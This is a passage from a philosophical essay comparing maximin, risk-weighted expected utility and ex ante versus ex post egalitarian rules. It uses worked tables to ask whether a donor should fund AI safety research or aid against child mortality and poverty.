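In harder cases, maximin can be ruinous. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. It could remove any of these dangers, but only at great expense. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on one possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the dangers it knows are likely. A donor who gives everything to AI safety because the worst case for AI is so bad makes a similar mistake if the money does little about that worst case and could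 have prevented deaths from malaria.

Sunstein suggests that governments ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Governments can often answer both questions without probabilities. He thinks strong protective measures, including for AI, are reasonable when the threat of catastrophe is real enough and waiting would be imprudent, even if some measures turn out to have been unnecessary. This gives governments a good reason to regulate AI, but it is much less helpful to a donor choosing between charities.

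He also cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people rejected both the difference principle and the highest average. They preferred a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Sunstein thinks sensible people would treat catastrophes in much the same way, wanting protection against disaster but limiting what they would give up for it.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

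Buchak's alternative uses probabilities but counts bad outcomes for more than their probability. Under ordinary expected utility, a 90% chance of survival gets a weight of 0.9. Under what she calls risk-weighted expected utility, a cautious person gives it less, and the remaining weight goes to extinction. With one bad outcome and one good outcome, the value of an option is

bad value + r(p) × (good value − bad value)

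where p is the probability of the good outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^2.5, which Buchak uses as an example of a very cautious attitude, a 90% chance of survival counts as 77% and a 95% chance counts as 88%.

The two programmes were equally good on average, so the table below shows the effect of caution alone. The third row uses p to the power 100, which represents an absurdly cautious attitude, close to maximin.

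| How the person chooses | Neither | Safety research | Aid | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 90 | 95 | 95 | Tie |
| Extra weight, p^2.5 | 77 | 88 | 82 | Safety research |
| Extreme weight, p^100 | 0 | 0.6 | 5 | Aid |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 5 | Aid |

A moderate amount of extra caution favours preventing extinction. Much more caution favours aid again, because someone that cautious acts as if extinction were almost certain to happen anyway. So maximin is not a purer form of the concern to prevent extinction.

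Buchak's climate example shows that giving extra weight to worse outcomes can change a decision, even when the weighting is less extreme than maximin. One policy lets industry emit freely and leaves a 5% chance of drastic warming. The other limits emissions and leaves a 1% chance. For future people, drastic warming is worth −10,000 under either policy. Without it, the first policy gives them 500 and the second gives them 0. Free emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. With the weighting p^2.5, limiting emissions scores higher, at about −248 compared with −764. Maximin doesn't rank one policy above the other, because the worst outcome of both is −10,000.

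Buchak argues for caution in charity on the grounds that people who take risks on behalf of others, without knowing how those others feel about risk, should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them with broken back seatbelts, but not to arrive late after fixing the belts. Very tentatively, Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. The p^2.5 attitude is close to this limit, while maximin goes far beyond it because it gives the better outcomes no weight.

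If the chance of extinction is 10%, p^2.5 makes the tiny reduction from a small donation count for a little over twice as much as expected utility does, and the multiple never exceeds 2.5, however small the risk. Aid that is equally good in every state has the same value under both. A donor who thinks $10,000 does nearly as much good through AI safety as through aid could reasonably choose AI safety out of caution. If the donor thinks aid does ten times as much good, this kind of caution isn't enough to change the choice.

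This repair keeps little of maximin. Bad outcomes still get more weight than their probability alone would give them, but probabilities and good outcomes also count, and no outcome has absolute priority. Harsanyi's New Yorker can therefore fly to Chicago, even while giving a plane crash somewhat more weight than its probability warrants. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving bad outcomes extra weight also supports the difference principle and precautionary principles better than appealing to unknown probabilities does.

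The difference between these two foundations matters for charity, because a dislike of unknown probabilities can count against AI safety. In another of Buchak's examples, one programme cuts the chance of an existential disaster by about one percentage point, and a steady programme is certain to do as much good as the first does on average. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes favours the first programme. But if the size of the reduction is unknown and could be anywhere from zero to two percentage points, a person who dislikes unknown probabilities will prefer the steady programme. Someone who also gives extra weight to bad outcomes could choose either, depending on which attitude is stronger.

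The usual argument that uncertainty favours AI safety is therefore too simple. Uncertainty about the size of the risk may be a reason for caution, and a programme sure to halve the risk would do most good if the risk turned out to be high. But if we don't know whether the programme works, we have a reason to give the money to something else.

Some outcomes may also be worse than extinction, such as the billion years of misery described in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), and outcome maximin would then favour preventing those instead. Giving bad outcomes extra weight can have a similar effect. Pettigrew supposes that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one slightly more likely, because humanity has to survive for either to happen. For a cautious enough person, the added chance of misery can outweigh the larger added chance of happiness,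 so preventing extinction seems to make things worse. Pettigrew expects many readers to find this troubling and looks for ways to resist it. The argument depends on speculative probabilities and would not apply to safety research that made the miserable futures less likely too. But a donor who wants to give bad outcomes extra weight has to consider what kind of future the money would help to bring about, as well as whether humanity survives.

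## Deciding who is worst off

A donor who wants to help the worst-off person, rather than prevent the worst outcome, has to decide who that person is. A baby who dies a few days after birth has arguably had a worse life than any poor adult, though most people would look for the worst off among the extremely poor. The answer depends on whether the donor compares individuals or groups, considers the present or whole lives, and measures money or well-being, and on how the donor counts the length of a life.

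### A person or a class

Rawls judged a society from the position of a representative member of each class, and he admitted that any line around the lowest class would be somewhat arbitrary. He suggested setting the line at either the income of unskilled workers or half the median income, and he thought the second had the merit of drawing attention to the distance between the poorest people and the average citizen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes a simpler definition from his later work, the people in "the lowest income class with the least expectations". All of these definitions describe a position that different people can hold, so if a reform lifted unskilled workers above small farmers, the farmers would become the least advantaged.

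Rawls focused on the least advantaged class rather than the worst-off individual partly because nobody can keep track of how every individual is doing, and almost any policy leaves somebody worse off. Free trade may hurt the workers in one industry, for example, but Rawls would allow it if it helped the least advantaged class. If only the worst-off individual mattered, a single unlucky worker might be enough to rule it out.

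Donors have a further reason to think about groups. *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026) presents United Nations estimates that about 2.3 million babies died in their first month in 2024. Saving one of them would be very good, but it would not make the shortest life any longer, because other babies would still die within minutes of birth. Under strict maximin applied to individual lives, saving the baby would therefore count for nothing, just as halving the risk of extinction counts for nothing under outcome maximin. If the donor compares groups instead, saving the baby counts because it slightly raises a group's life expectancy.

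Which group is worst off can depend on how we divide people into groups. Żuradzki (2026), in *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism*, imagines a virus and two groups of a million people, one aged 55 to 64 and the other 65 to 74. The younger group goes out more, so 33.4% of them catch the virus, compared with 10% of the older group. The virus kills 0.75% of the younger people who catch it and 2.5% of the older ones. We would therefore expect 2,505 deaths in the younger group and 2,500 in the older, which makes the younger group very slightly worse off. But if we compare only the people who catch the virus, the older ones are more than three times as likely to die.

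The choice of groups can also change what seems fair. In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, the health economist Alan Williams (2001) describes two groups of equal size with life expectancies of 78 and 73. They could be babies born to professionals and to unskilled manual workers, or they could be girls and boys, since the gap was about the same. Williams wanted to ask the public whether who the groups were should affect how much priority the shorter-lived group gets. A donor who thinks it should is probably considering the causes of a disadvantage as well as its size.

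Williams also proposed a way to measure how much people care about the gap. One policy adds two years to everybody's life, and another adds four years to the lives of the worse-off group only. People who choose the second policy then choose again, with the worse-off group's gain reduced to three years and then to two. Somebody following maximin would prefer the targeted policy at four years and at three, but would have no reason to prefer it at two, when the worse-off group gains the same from either policy. Anyone who still chooses it wants equality for its own sake, which is different from wanting to help the worst off.

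### People outside Rawls's measure

Rawls assumed that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities were "within the normal range", so that questions about health care did not arise. He wanted to begin with people who take a full part in society throughout their lives. He worried that harder cases would distract us by making us think of people "distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety".

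Rawls's definition of the least advantaged leaves out many of the people a donor might think of first, such as a child who dies at two or somebody too ill ever to work, because they never take part in economic life. He restricted it this way because he was looking for fair terms between people who produce things together, not because he thought the others were unimportant. A donor deciding whom to help doesn't have that reason and can drop the restriction.

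### Today or a whole life

The World Bank counts people who are poor this year. Żuradzki notes that most philosophers who write about priority for the worse off compare whole lives instead. One argument for doing so is that the same person lives through every stage of a life, so good years can make up for bad ones.

In *Health, priority to the worse off, and time*, Herlitz (2018) tests this approach on pairs of imaginary people who all live to 80. He measures their health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year at half of full health counts as 0.5.

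| Person | Health to age 40 | Health from 41 to 80 | QALYs still to come at 41 | Lifetime QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24 | 44 |
| Jerry | 1 | 0.6 | 24 | 64 |
| Sarah | 0.3 | 0.9, then 0.8 | 34 | 46 |
| Theresa | 1 | 0.3 | 12 | 52 |

At 41, Oscar and Jerry have the same health and the same prospects. Herlitz thinks Oscar is worse off because of the forty bad years behind him, which seems right. Sarah's life as a whole has also been worse than Theresa's. But at 41 Sarah is nearly well, while Theresa is very ill with little hope of getting better, and Herlitz would help Theresa first. He concludes that people's whole lives and their present and future health both matter, but that neither always decides who is worst off.

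The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected to comparing only whole lives. He imagined a city in which everybody has a good youth and a much worse old age. Nobody has a worse life overall than anybody else, so someone who compares only whole lives has no special reason to improve old age. According to *Health(care) and the temporal subject*, McKerlie thought the city was clearly unjust because it neglected people when they were badly off.

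These are good reasons to care about present suffering. But the choice between AI safety and aid is largely about deaths, and a dead person has no present condition to measure, so someone who looks only at the present can't count an early death as a misfortune once it has happened. Whole lives are therefore the better main measure for this choice, with some extra concern for people suffering today.

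### Money or well-being

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit mentions that people can be worse off by being poorer or less happy, or by having fewer opportunities, worse health or a shorter life. Rawls compared people by their primary goods, such as rights and income, because people can check whether others have these, but are unlikely ever to agree on how to measure happiness or on which lives are most worth living. He also thought people could adjust their aims to what they could fairly expect to have.

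Another advantage of the difference principle is that it requires very little measurement. Once we know which class is at the bottom, we only need to know whether a change makes that class better or worse off, not how far it is below the others. This helps only donors who give the worst off absolute priority, since anyone else has to compare amounts.

But money is a bad measure of who is worst off when people are dying. A rich person with a fatal illness may have nothing useful to spend it on. Poverty figures also count only the living, so a child's death in a very poor household looks like an improvement, because the number of people in extreme poverty falls by one and everyone else in the household has a larger share of its money.

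QALYs avoid that mistake, but they cover only health. A healthy farmer on $2 a day and a healthy banker have the same score. Well-being includes everything that makes a life go well, which is closer to what a donor cares about but much harder to calculate. Herlitz points out that even adding up well-being over a lifetime may be wrong. A life with 35 units of well-being in the first half and 20 in the second may not be worth 55 as a whole.

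### How length of life counts

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about how soon people should want superintelligent AI, describes four ways in which length of life could affect who is worse off:

1. **Years remaining.** The person with the least time left is worst off, because it is unfortunate to be about to sicken and die.
2. **Years already had.** The youngest person is worst off, because older people have had more of life.
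3. **Total years.** The person whose whole life will be shortest is worst off, whatever their age today.
4. **A full cup.** It is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer than that makes nobody significantly better off.

Bostrom argues against the view that young people should come first because they have had fewer years of life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease, which will kill both of them at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. If years already had were what mattered, the 10-year-old would have the stronger claim, which Bostrom finds implausible. He thinks either that their claims are equal, as they are if total years matter, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger, because the 20-year-old has only ten years left.

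Bostrom's example works because it separates the years someone has lived so far from the total years they will live, which usually go together. If a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old will both die tonight without treatment, the 20-year-old has had fewer years and will also have the shorter life, so the feeling that the 20-year-old should come first fits either measure. Some readers may favour the 20-year-old in Bostrom's example for a different reason, that the 10-year-old can wait longer for another dose. Bostrom rules this out by assuming that there is only one dose, but it may still affect people's reactions.

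Counting years remaining also has an odd result, since a 95-year-old who has had a happy life comes out worse off than almost anybody. Still, it has some influence on real decisions. In early 2021, most European countries first vaccinated the people most likely to die of COVID-19 if infected, which in practice meant the elderly. Żuradzki thinks this kind of policy may reflect special concern for people with the lowest chances of survival, though some governments said they simply wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible.

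The full cup resembles an older idea in health ethics called "fair innings", after a batter's turn in cricket. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as seventy years. On this view, people who get less have been cheated, and those who get more are "living on borrowed time". He treats age at death as only a first approximation, because the quality of the years matters too.

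Fair innings and the full cup give different reasons for the same number. Fair innings is about living as long as other people do, while the full cup is about how much another year is worth to the person who lives it. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, but a cup that was full at seventy would still be full at that age.

Bostrom rejects the full cup. He thinks people undervalue late years because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine might change. Even now, many old people value their extra years. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence against the full cup but not against fair innings, because a 90-year-old can want to go on living and still have had a larger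 share of life than a child who dies at five.

Some health economists use another measure, proportional shortfall, which is the share of a person's remaining healthy years that an illness takes away. An 85-year-old who would have had six more healthy years but now has half a year loses 92%, nearly as large a share as a newborn who loses a whole lifetime. *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs* compares this measure with lifetime QALYs and finds that it hides large differences in how much health people get over their lives. The public seems to prefer fair innings, since people's answers to hypothetical choices in *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* fitted it best and proportional shortfall second.

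### Four people compared

Four people are alive on the same day. A newborn in a poor country, whose family lives on $2.50 per person a day, will die in five days. A 30-year-old farmer in extreme poverty lives on $1.95 a day and will die at 65. A rich 85-year-old, who lives on $100 a day, has a fatal illness and six months to live. A rich two-year-old, who also lives on $100 a day, will die next month, when AI kills everyone. The four needn't all belong to the same future, and the farmer will live to 65 only if there is no catastrophe.

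In the table, 1 means worst off.

| Measure | Newborn | Poor 30-year-old | Rich 85-year-old | Rich two-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption today | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= |
| Rawls's classes | Left out | 1 | 2 | Left out |
| Years remaining | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Years already had | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total years | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Full cup at seventy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Lifetime well-being | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

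The farmer is worst off if the donor counts money or follows Rawls. The newborn is worst off on every measure that includes the length of life, followed by the rich two-year-old. If the donor counts only the years each person has left, even the rich 85-year-old is worse off than the farmer.

The last row depends on how good the farmer's life is. The farmer's 65 years are worth more in total than the two-year-old's two years if each of the farmer's years is worth at least about a thirtieth of one of the child's. Most poor people's lives are surely far better than that. But someone whose life contained more suffering than good would rank below even the newborn, and such people exist in rich countries as well as poor ones.

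It is also reasonable to doubt that the newborn is the worst off. A five-day-old baby has no plans and hardly any awareness of having a life to lose, so some people think dying at that age is less of a misfortune than dying at two or ten. If they are right, the worst-off people may be slightly older children.

### Children who die young

Comparing whole lives therefore shifts the focus from poor people in general to people who die in early childhood. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that about 2.3 million newborns and 2.6 million older children under five died in 2024, or 4.9 million in all. Sub-Saharan Africa had 31% of the world's births and 58% of these deaths, and Southern Asia had 25% of the deaths. High-income countries had 10% of births and 1% of these deaths.

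Most of these children were almost certainly poor by the standards of rich countries. The figures don't measure how many lived below the World Bank's line. Only 31% of the deaths were in low-income countries, and many more were in middle-income ones. The two groups overlap but are not the same, since most people in extreme poverty survive childhood and some of the children who die come from families above the line.

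UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that proven, low-cost treatment and prevention could stop most deaths of children under five. Malaria, for example, causes 17% of the deaths between one month and five years, or roughly 440,000 a year. If current trends continue, 27.3 million children under five will die before 2030, compared with 9.9 million if every country had the average death rates of high-income countries.

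How a donor decides who is worst off affects the choice between kinds of aid as well as the choice between aid and AI safety. If the donor judges by how much money people have, cash for poor households is a natural choice. A donor who compares whole lives has more reason to fund malaria prevention or better care at birth, unless giving families cash would save as many children.

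## Combining persons and outcomes in one table

The newborn, the farmer and the two rich people compared above each had one definite lifespan. A donor deciding today doesn't know which future will happen, so each person has several possible lives, one for each state of the world. These lives fit in a table with a row for each person and a column for each state, where each cell gives that person's level in that state.

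Anyone who wants to improve the worst outcome compares the columns of this table, while anyone who wants to help the worst-off person compares the rows. Comparing rows is hard because the person who is worst off in one column may be among the best off in another. If humanity survives, a rich baby will probably have a much better life than a poor adult, but in an AI catastrophe the baby may have the worse life.

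### Four ways to find the minimum

Mongin and Pivato describe three ways of applying maximin to such a table. In the formulas below, x(i, s) is person i's level in state s, and p(s) is the probability of that state. The last row adds outcome maximin, assuming that a state's value is the total of everyone's levels in it.

| Rule | Value of an option | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cell minimum | The lowest number anywhere in the table | min over i and s of x(i, s) |
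| Ex ante maximin | The lowest of people's expected levels | min over i of [sum over s of p(s) × x(i, s)] |
| Ex post maximin | The expected value of the lowest level in each state | sum over s of p(s) × [min over i of x(i, s)] |
| Outcome maximin | The lowest column total | min over s of [sum over i of x(i, s)] |

Under every rule, the best option is the one with the highest value. The ex ante ("before the event") rule compares people's prospects, and the ex post ("after the event") rule compares what they end up with.

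Some researchers use "ex post" only for a guarantee that holds however things turn out, but the ex post rule here averages over states. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to put a shared facility, draws the same distinction between ex ante and ex post as this section, but with costs in place of benefits. It compares the largest expected cost to any person with the expected value of the largest cost.

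### An insurance example

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the rules with two people and two policies. Person 2 has a safe income, but person 1 will lose money in state 1, perhaps through illness or unemployment. Policy A changes nothing, while policy B insures person 1, partly at person 2's expense. State 1 has a probability of 30%, and the numbers are gains or losses of money.

| | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (70%) | Expected value |
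|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | | | |
| Person 1 | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Person 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest level | −1 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Total | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| **Policy B** | | | |
| Person 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest level | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 4.4 |

The ex ante rule favours A, because the lowest expected level is 2.5 under A and 2 under B. The ex post rule favours B (1.7 against 1.45), as do the cell minimum (1 against −1) and outcome maximin (3 against 1.5).

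The ex ante and ex post rules disagree only when the probability of state 1, the unlucky state, is between 20% and 40%. Below that range both favour leaving things alone, and above it both favour insurance.

The ex post value can never be higher than the ex ante value. In each state, nobody's level is below the lowest level, so the average of the lowest levels can't exceed any person's average, including the lowest average. The two values are equal if the same person is at the bottom in every state. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) uses the term "no reranking" for cases where people keep the same order in every state, and in those cases the two rules always agree. Under policy A, person 1 is at the bottom in state 1 and person 2 in state 2, which is why the ex post value of 1.45 is so far below the ex ante value of 2.5.

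Mongin and Pivato consider the cell minimum too crude when society can estimate the probabilities. It counts only one person's bad luck in one state and ignores how that person does in other states and how other people do in the same one. That leaves the ex ante and ex post rules. At first the ex post rule looks like the better reading of Rawls, because it favours insurance across a wider range of probabilities and Rawls described his principle as strongly egalitarian.

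### Why Mongin and Pivato recommend a mixture

A simpler example changed their minds. It comes from *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, in which Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler wanted to take account of unequal prospects and unequal results together. Two people's payoffs depend on a fair coin toss. Under policy X, both get 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Under Y, person 1 gets 1 and person 2 gets 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Under Z, person 1 gets 1 and person 2 gets 0 either way.

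| Policy | Heads: persons 1 and 2 | Tails: persons 1 and 2 | Ex ante | Ex post | Equal mixture | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Z | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who cares about equality would probably rank X first, because the two people have equal prospects and always end up equal. They would put Y second, because only the prospects are equal, and Z last. The ex ante rule scores X and Y the same, and the ex post rule scores Y and Z the same. Averaging the two values gives the right order.

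Mongin and Pivato therefore recommend a mixed rule, which gives a weight α to the ex ante value and 1 − α to the ex post value:

α × (ex ante value) + (1 − α) × (ex post value)

They argue for this form partly by assuming that if one policy is better than another both ex ante and ex post, it should be better overall. They don't say what α should be, and leave society to decide how much each kind of equality matters.

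Outcome maximin reverses the egalitarian ranking. It ranks X last because X is the only policy under which everybody might get nothing. It ranks Z higher, even though one person certainly gets nothing under Z. So a donor can't treat concern for the worst outcome as a rough substitute for concern for the worst-off person.

The same conflict appears with larger disasters. Suppose that one policy is certain to kill a tenth of humanity, chosen at random, and another has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If a full life is worth 70 and dying now is worth 0, each person's expected level is 63 under both policies, so the ex ante rule ranks them equally. Outcome maximin favours losing a tenth of humanity for certain. The ex post rule favours risking extinction, by 63 to 0, because there is then a 90% chance that nobody ends up with 0.

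Many people will find that result alarming. Fleurbaey discusses the idea that a disaster for the whole population must be avoided no matter what, and finds it attractive only because such a disaster might also prevent later generations from existing. If so, those generations should have their own rows in the table. He also notes, following Ralph Keeney, that avoiding shared disasters in this way concentrates the risk on some people, which is unfair to them. This is a good reply for those willing to count future people, but others have to accept that the ex post rule makes a shared catastrophe look better than a smaller one with certain victims.

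### Aid and safety research in the same table

Suppose the two people affected are a poor adult aged 28 and a rich newborn. An AI catastrophe, if it comes, will kill both in two years. The numbers below measure whole lives in good life-years, which are like QALYs but cover well-being as a whole. Each of the adult's years counts as half a good life-year, so living to 60 gives 30 and dying at 30 gives 15. The newborn's years count in full, so living to 75 gives 75 and dying at two gives 2.

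Two large programmes, aid and safety research, cost the same. The newborn's family helps to pay for whichever is chosen, so the child loses one good life-year if humanity survives. Aid gives the adult one extra good life-year, but too late to help if the catastrophe happens. Safety research halves the risk of catastrophe. All these numbers are invented.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Poor adult: survival, catastrophe | Rich newborn: survival, catastrophe |
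|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30, 15 | 75, 2 |
| Aid | 10% | 31, 15 | 74, 2 |
| Safety research | 5% | 30, 15 | 74, 2 |
| Perfect protection | 0% | 30, – | 74, – |

The four rules give these values:

| Option | Ex ante | Ex post | Cell minimum | Lowest column total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.5 | 27.2 | 2 | 17 |
| Aid | 29.4 | 28.1 | 2 | 17 |
| Safety research | 29.25 | 28.6 | 2 | 17 |
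| Perfect protection | 30 | 30 | 30 | 104 |

Judged by prospects, the poor adult is the worst-off person, with 28.5 expected good life-years if the donor does nothing, compared with 67.7 for the newborn. Aid has a 90% chance of giving the adult one more good life-year, an expected gain of 0.9. Safety research reduces the adult's risk of losing 15 good life-years by five percentage points, an expected gain of 0.75. Aid is therefore the better choice by this measure, because it raises the adult's expected good life-years to 29.4, compared with 29.25 for safety research.

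If we judge by results, who is worst off depends on what happens. If humanity survives, it is the poor adult, with 30, but in the catastrophe it is the rich newborn, with only 2. Safety research makes it five percentage points more likely that the lowest level will be 30 rather than 2, which raises the expected lowest level by 1.4. Aid still raises it by 0.9, so safety research scores higher, 28.6 to 28.1.

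The same numbers give the break-even risk reduction, which is the cut in the probability of catastrophe at which safety research does as much good as aid. It is 6 percentage points under the ex ante rule (0.9 ÷ 15) and about 3.2 under the ex post rule (0.9 ÷ 28). If a programme cuts the risk by an amount between those figures, the ex post rule favours safety research and the ex ante rule favours aid.

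The cell minimum and outcome maximin rank aid and safety research equally. A smaller chance of catastrophe leaves the newborn's 2 and the column total of 17 unchanged, so safety research improves them only if it eliminates the risk. If the aid arrived at once and raised the adult's 15 to 15.1, outcome maximin would favour aid, as it did when aid improved both futures in the earlier example. The cell minimum would still be 2, because the money would go to the adult.

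The two rows have to stand for groups, with each cell giving the group's average. If every individual had a row, babies who die within minutes of birth would keep the lowest level in both columns, and therefore the ex post value, close to 0 whatever the donor did. This problem affects the ex ante rule less, because nobody can identify most of these babies in advance.

Aid narrowly beats safety research under the ex ante rule only because the rule gives the poor adult almost absolute priority. Aid is worth 0.15 more years (about eight weeks) of good life to the adult than safety research is, but safety research is worth 3.6 more years to the newborn. Aid is better only if a gain to the adult matters more than 24 times as much as an equal gain to the newborn.

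Mongin and Pivato also describe softer rules that give the better-off person some weight. One version gives the lower of two levels a weight of two-thirds and the higher a weight of one-third. In the insurance example, this raises the probability at which insurance becomes worthwhile from 20% to 33% under the ex post rule, and from 40% to 58% under the ex ante rule. In the AI example, safety research scores higher under both rules, by about 43.0 to 41.9 ex ante and 42.8 to 41.4 ex post. A prioritarian, who thinks benefits matter more the worse off people are but gives nobody absolute priority, could therefore judge by prospects and still choose safety research.

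### The case for judging prospects

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether to judge policies by people's prospects or by their results. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, called this the "ex ante/ex post" problem and said it had received far too little attention. Part of the difficulty comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. He showed that if society maximises expected social value, and also respects everyone's expected interests whenever they all agree, it has to judge policies by a weighted sum of people's well-being, which leaves no room for extra concern for the worst off. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) conclude that anyone who wants to be more egalitarian has to choose between "irrationality and paternalism".

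People who judge by results can be charged with paternalism. In the insurance example, the ex post rule favours B even though A gives both people a higher expected income (2.5 instead of 2.4 for person 1, and 2.5 instead of 2 for person 2). An official who chose B would override both people's expected interests. With money this might be sensible, since losing a dollar hurts more when a person has few, and both people might want the insurance. But if the numbers measured well-being, neither would have a selfish reason to want it.

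In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave another reason for looking at prospects. Suppose that only one of two people can have a prize. Most people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the prize to one of them outright, though one person ends up without it either way. This is the choice between Y and Z. The ex post rule gives both policies 0, so it ignores the unfairness of never giving person 2 a chance. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit Diamond with bringing risk into the egalitarian case against utilitarianism, which also obliged egalitarians to explain how their own view dealt with risk.

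The most serious objection to judging by prospects is that it can lead us to approve something everyone knows will turn out badly. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people in the tropics, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. In both cases the distribution of well-being will be much worse than it is now. But since each person might gain or lose, nobody's expected level of well-being has to fall, and the change then qualifies as harmless under the ex ante rule.

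Critics add that someone who cares about equal prospects should never stop tossing the coin, because once person 1 has won, prospects are unequal again and another toss would restore equality. Defenders reply that people need equal prospects only at the relevant time, so one fair toss is enough. That seems right for a prize, but it is less clear what the relevant time would be for a poor adult and a rich newborn, whose prospects have been unequal since birth.

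### The case for judging results

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, build their argument around two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless treated. A stranger, Teresa, has enough resources to make one of two medicines for both of them. The first will leave both children with considerably impaired sight, which is worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second will give one child full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. Each child is equally likely to be the one who gets full sight.

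The risky medicine has the higher expected value for each child, 0.825 compared with 0.8. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that if Teresa knew Bill would be the unlucky one, she should choose the equal medicine, because Bill's loss would matter more than Adam's gain. The same reasoning applies if she knew Adam would be unlucky. Since she would choose the equal medicine whichever fact she learned, she should choose it now. They call this the Principle of Full Information: if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should rank them that way before you find out which state you are in.

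Teresa could defend the risky medicine by saying that guardians acting for Adam and Bill would both have wanted it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians would agree only because they lacked information, and that one of them would object if fully informed. They apply this to relatively wealthy people deciding how to help strangers' children, and conclude that the fact that an option is in everyone's expected interest should carry no weight in that decision.

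Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are more cautious about public health. In 2009, a US government task force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. More women would die early of cancer as a result. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for a particular woman should go by her expected interests. But they think public officials also have a duty to the women who will end up worst off, even though nobody yet knows who those women are.

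This argument can accommodate Diamond's coin example. If a fair chance matters in itself, "severely impaired, but had an even chance of full sight" is a better result than "severely impaired and never had a chance". Teresa can compare results described this way and still follow the Principle of Full Information. Whether she should choose the risky medicine depends on how much having had a chance makes up for bad sight. Some philosophers think it doesn't make up for it at all, and that coin tosses are fair only because they prevent favouritism.

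Judging by results has another odd consequence, which Fleurbaey admits is a problem for his own approach. Suppose Ann can keep a certain 2 or take an even gamble between 5 and 0, and Bob is unaffected. If Bob has 10, the ex post value rises from 2 to 2.5 when Ann gambles, so she should. If Bob has 2, it falls from 2 to 1, so she shouldn't, even though her own options are the same. In real life, the dead are the people whose levels no risk can change, and it would be strange if how well they lived determined which risks the living should take. Leaving the dead out avoids this, but then the right decision can depend on when somebody makes it.

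### What the dispute means for the donor

Neither side's best argument settles the choice between aid and safety research. We can apply the Principle of Full Information by dividing the future into three cases. There is a 90% chance that humanity survives whichever programme gets the money, a 5% chance that it survives only if safety research gets the money, and a 5% chance that the catastrophe happens either way.

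| Lowest level in each case | Survival either way (90%) | Research prevents catastrophe (5%) | Catastrophe either way (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety research | 30 | 30 | 2 |

A donor who knew which case was real would choose aid in the first column and safety research in the second, and would have no preference in the third. Because the donor's choice differs between cases, the principle doesn't apply. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument has no force when only one person's interests are at stake or when everyone does well or badly together. An AI catastrophe is close to the latter, since it would be terrible for both the adult and the newborn.

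The charge of paternalism also fails. Aid is in the adult's expected interest and safety research is in the newborn's, so there is no unanimous preference to override. The remaining disagreement is about whom the donor should try to help. One donor may think that a poor adult, whose prospects are already the worst, has first claim on the money. Another may reply that if the catastrophe comes, good prospects will not have helped a child who dies in it at two.

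Judging by results doesn't always favour preventing extinction, either. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that people who doubt that many small claims can together outweigh a large one should reject the case for putting the very distant future first, whether they judge ex ante or ex post. She is objecting to arguments that rely on the enormous total good that efforts to help far-future people might do. The newborn in the table is already alive and stands to lose more than seventy years, so the example doesn't depend on that total.

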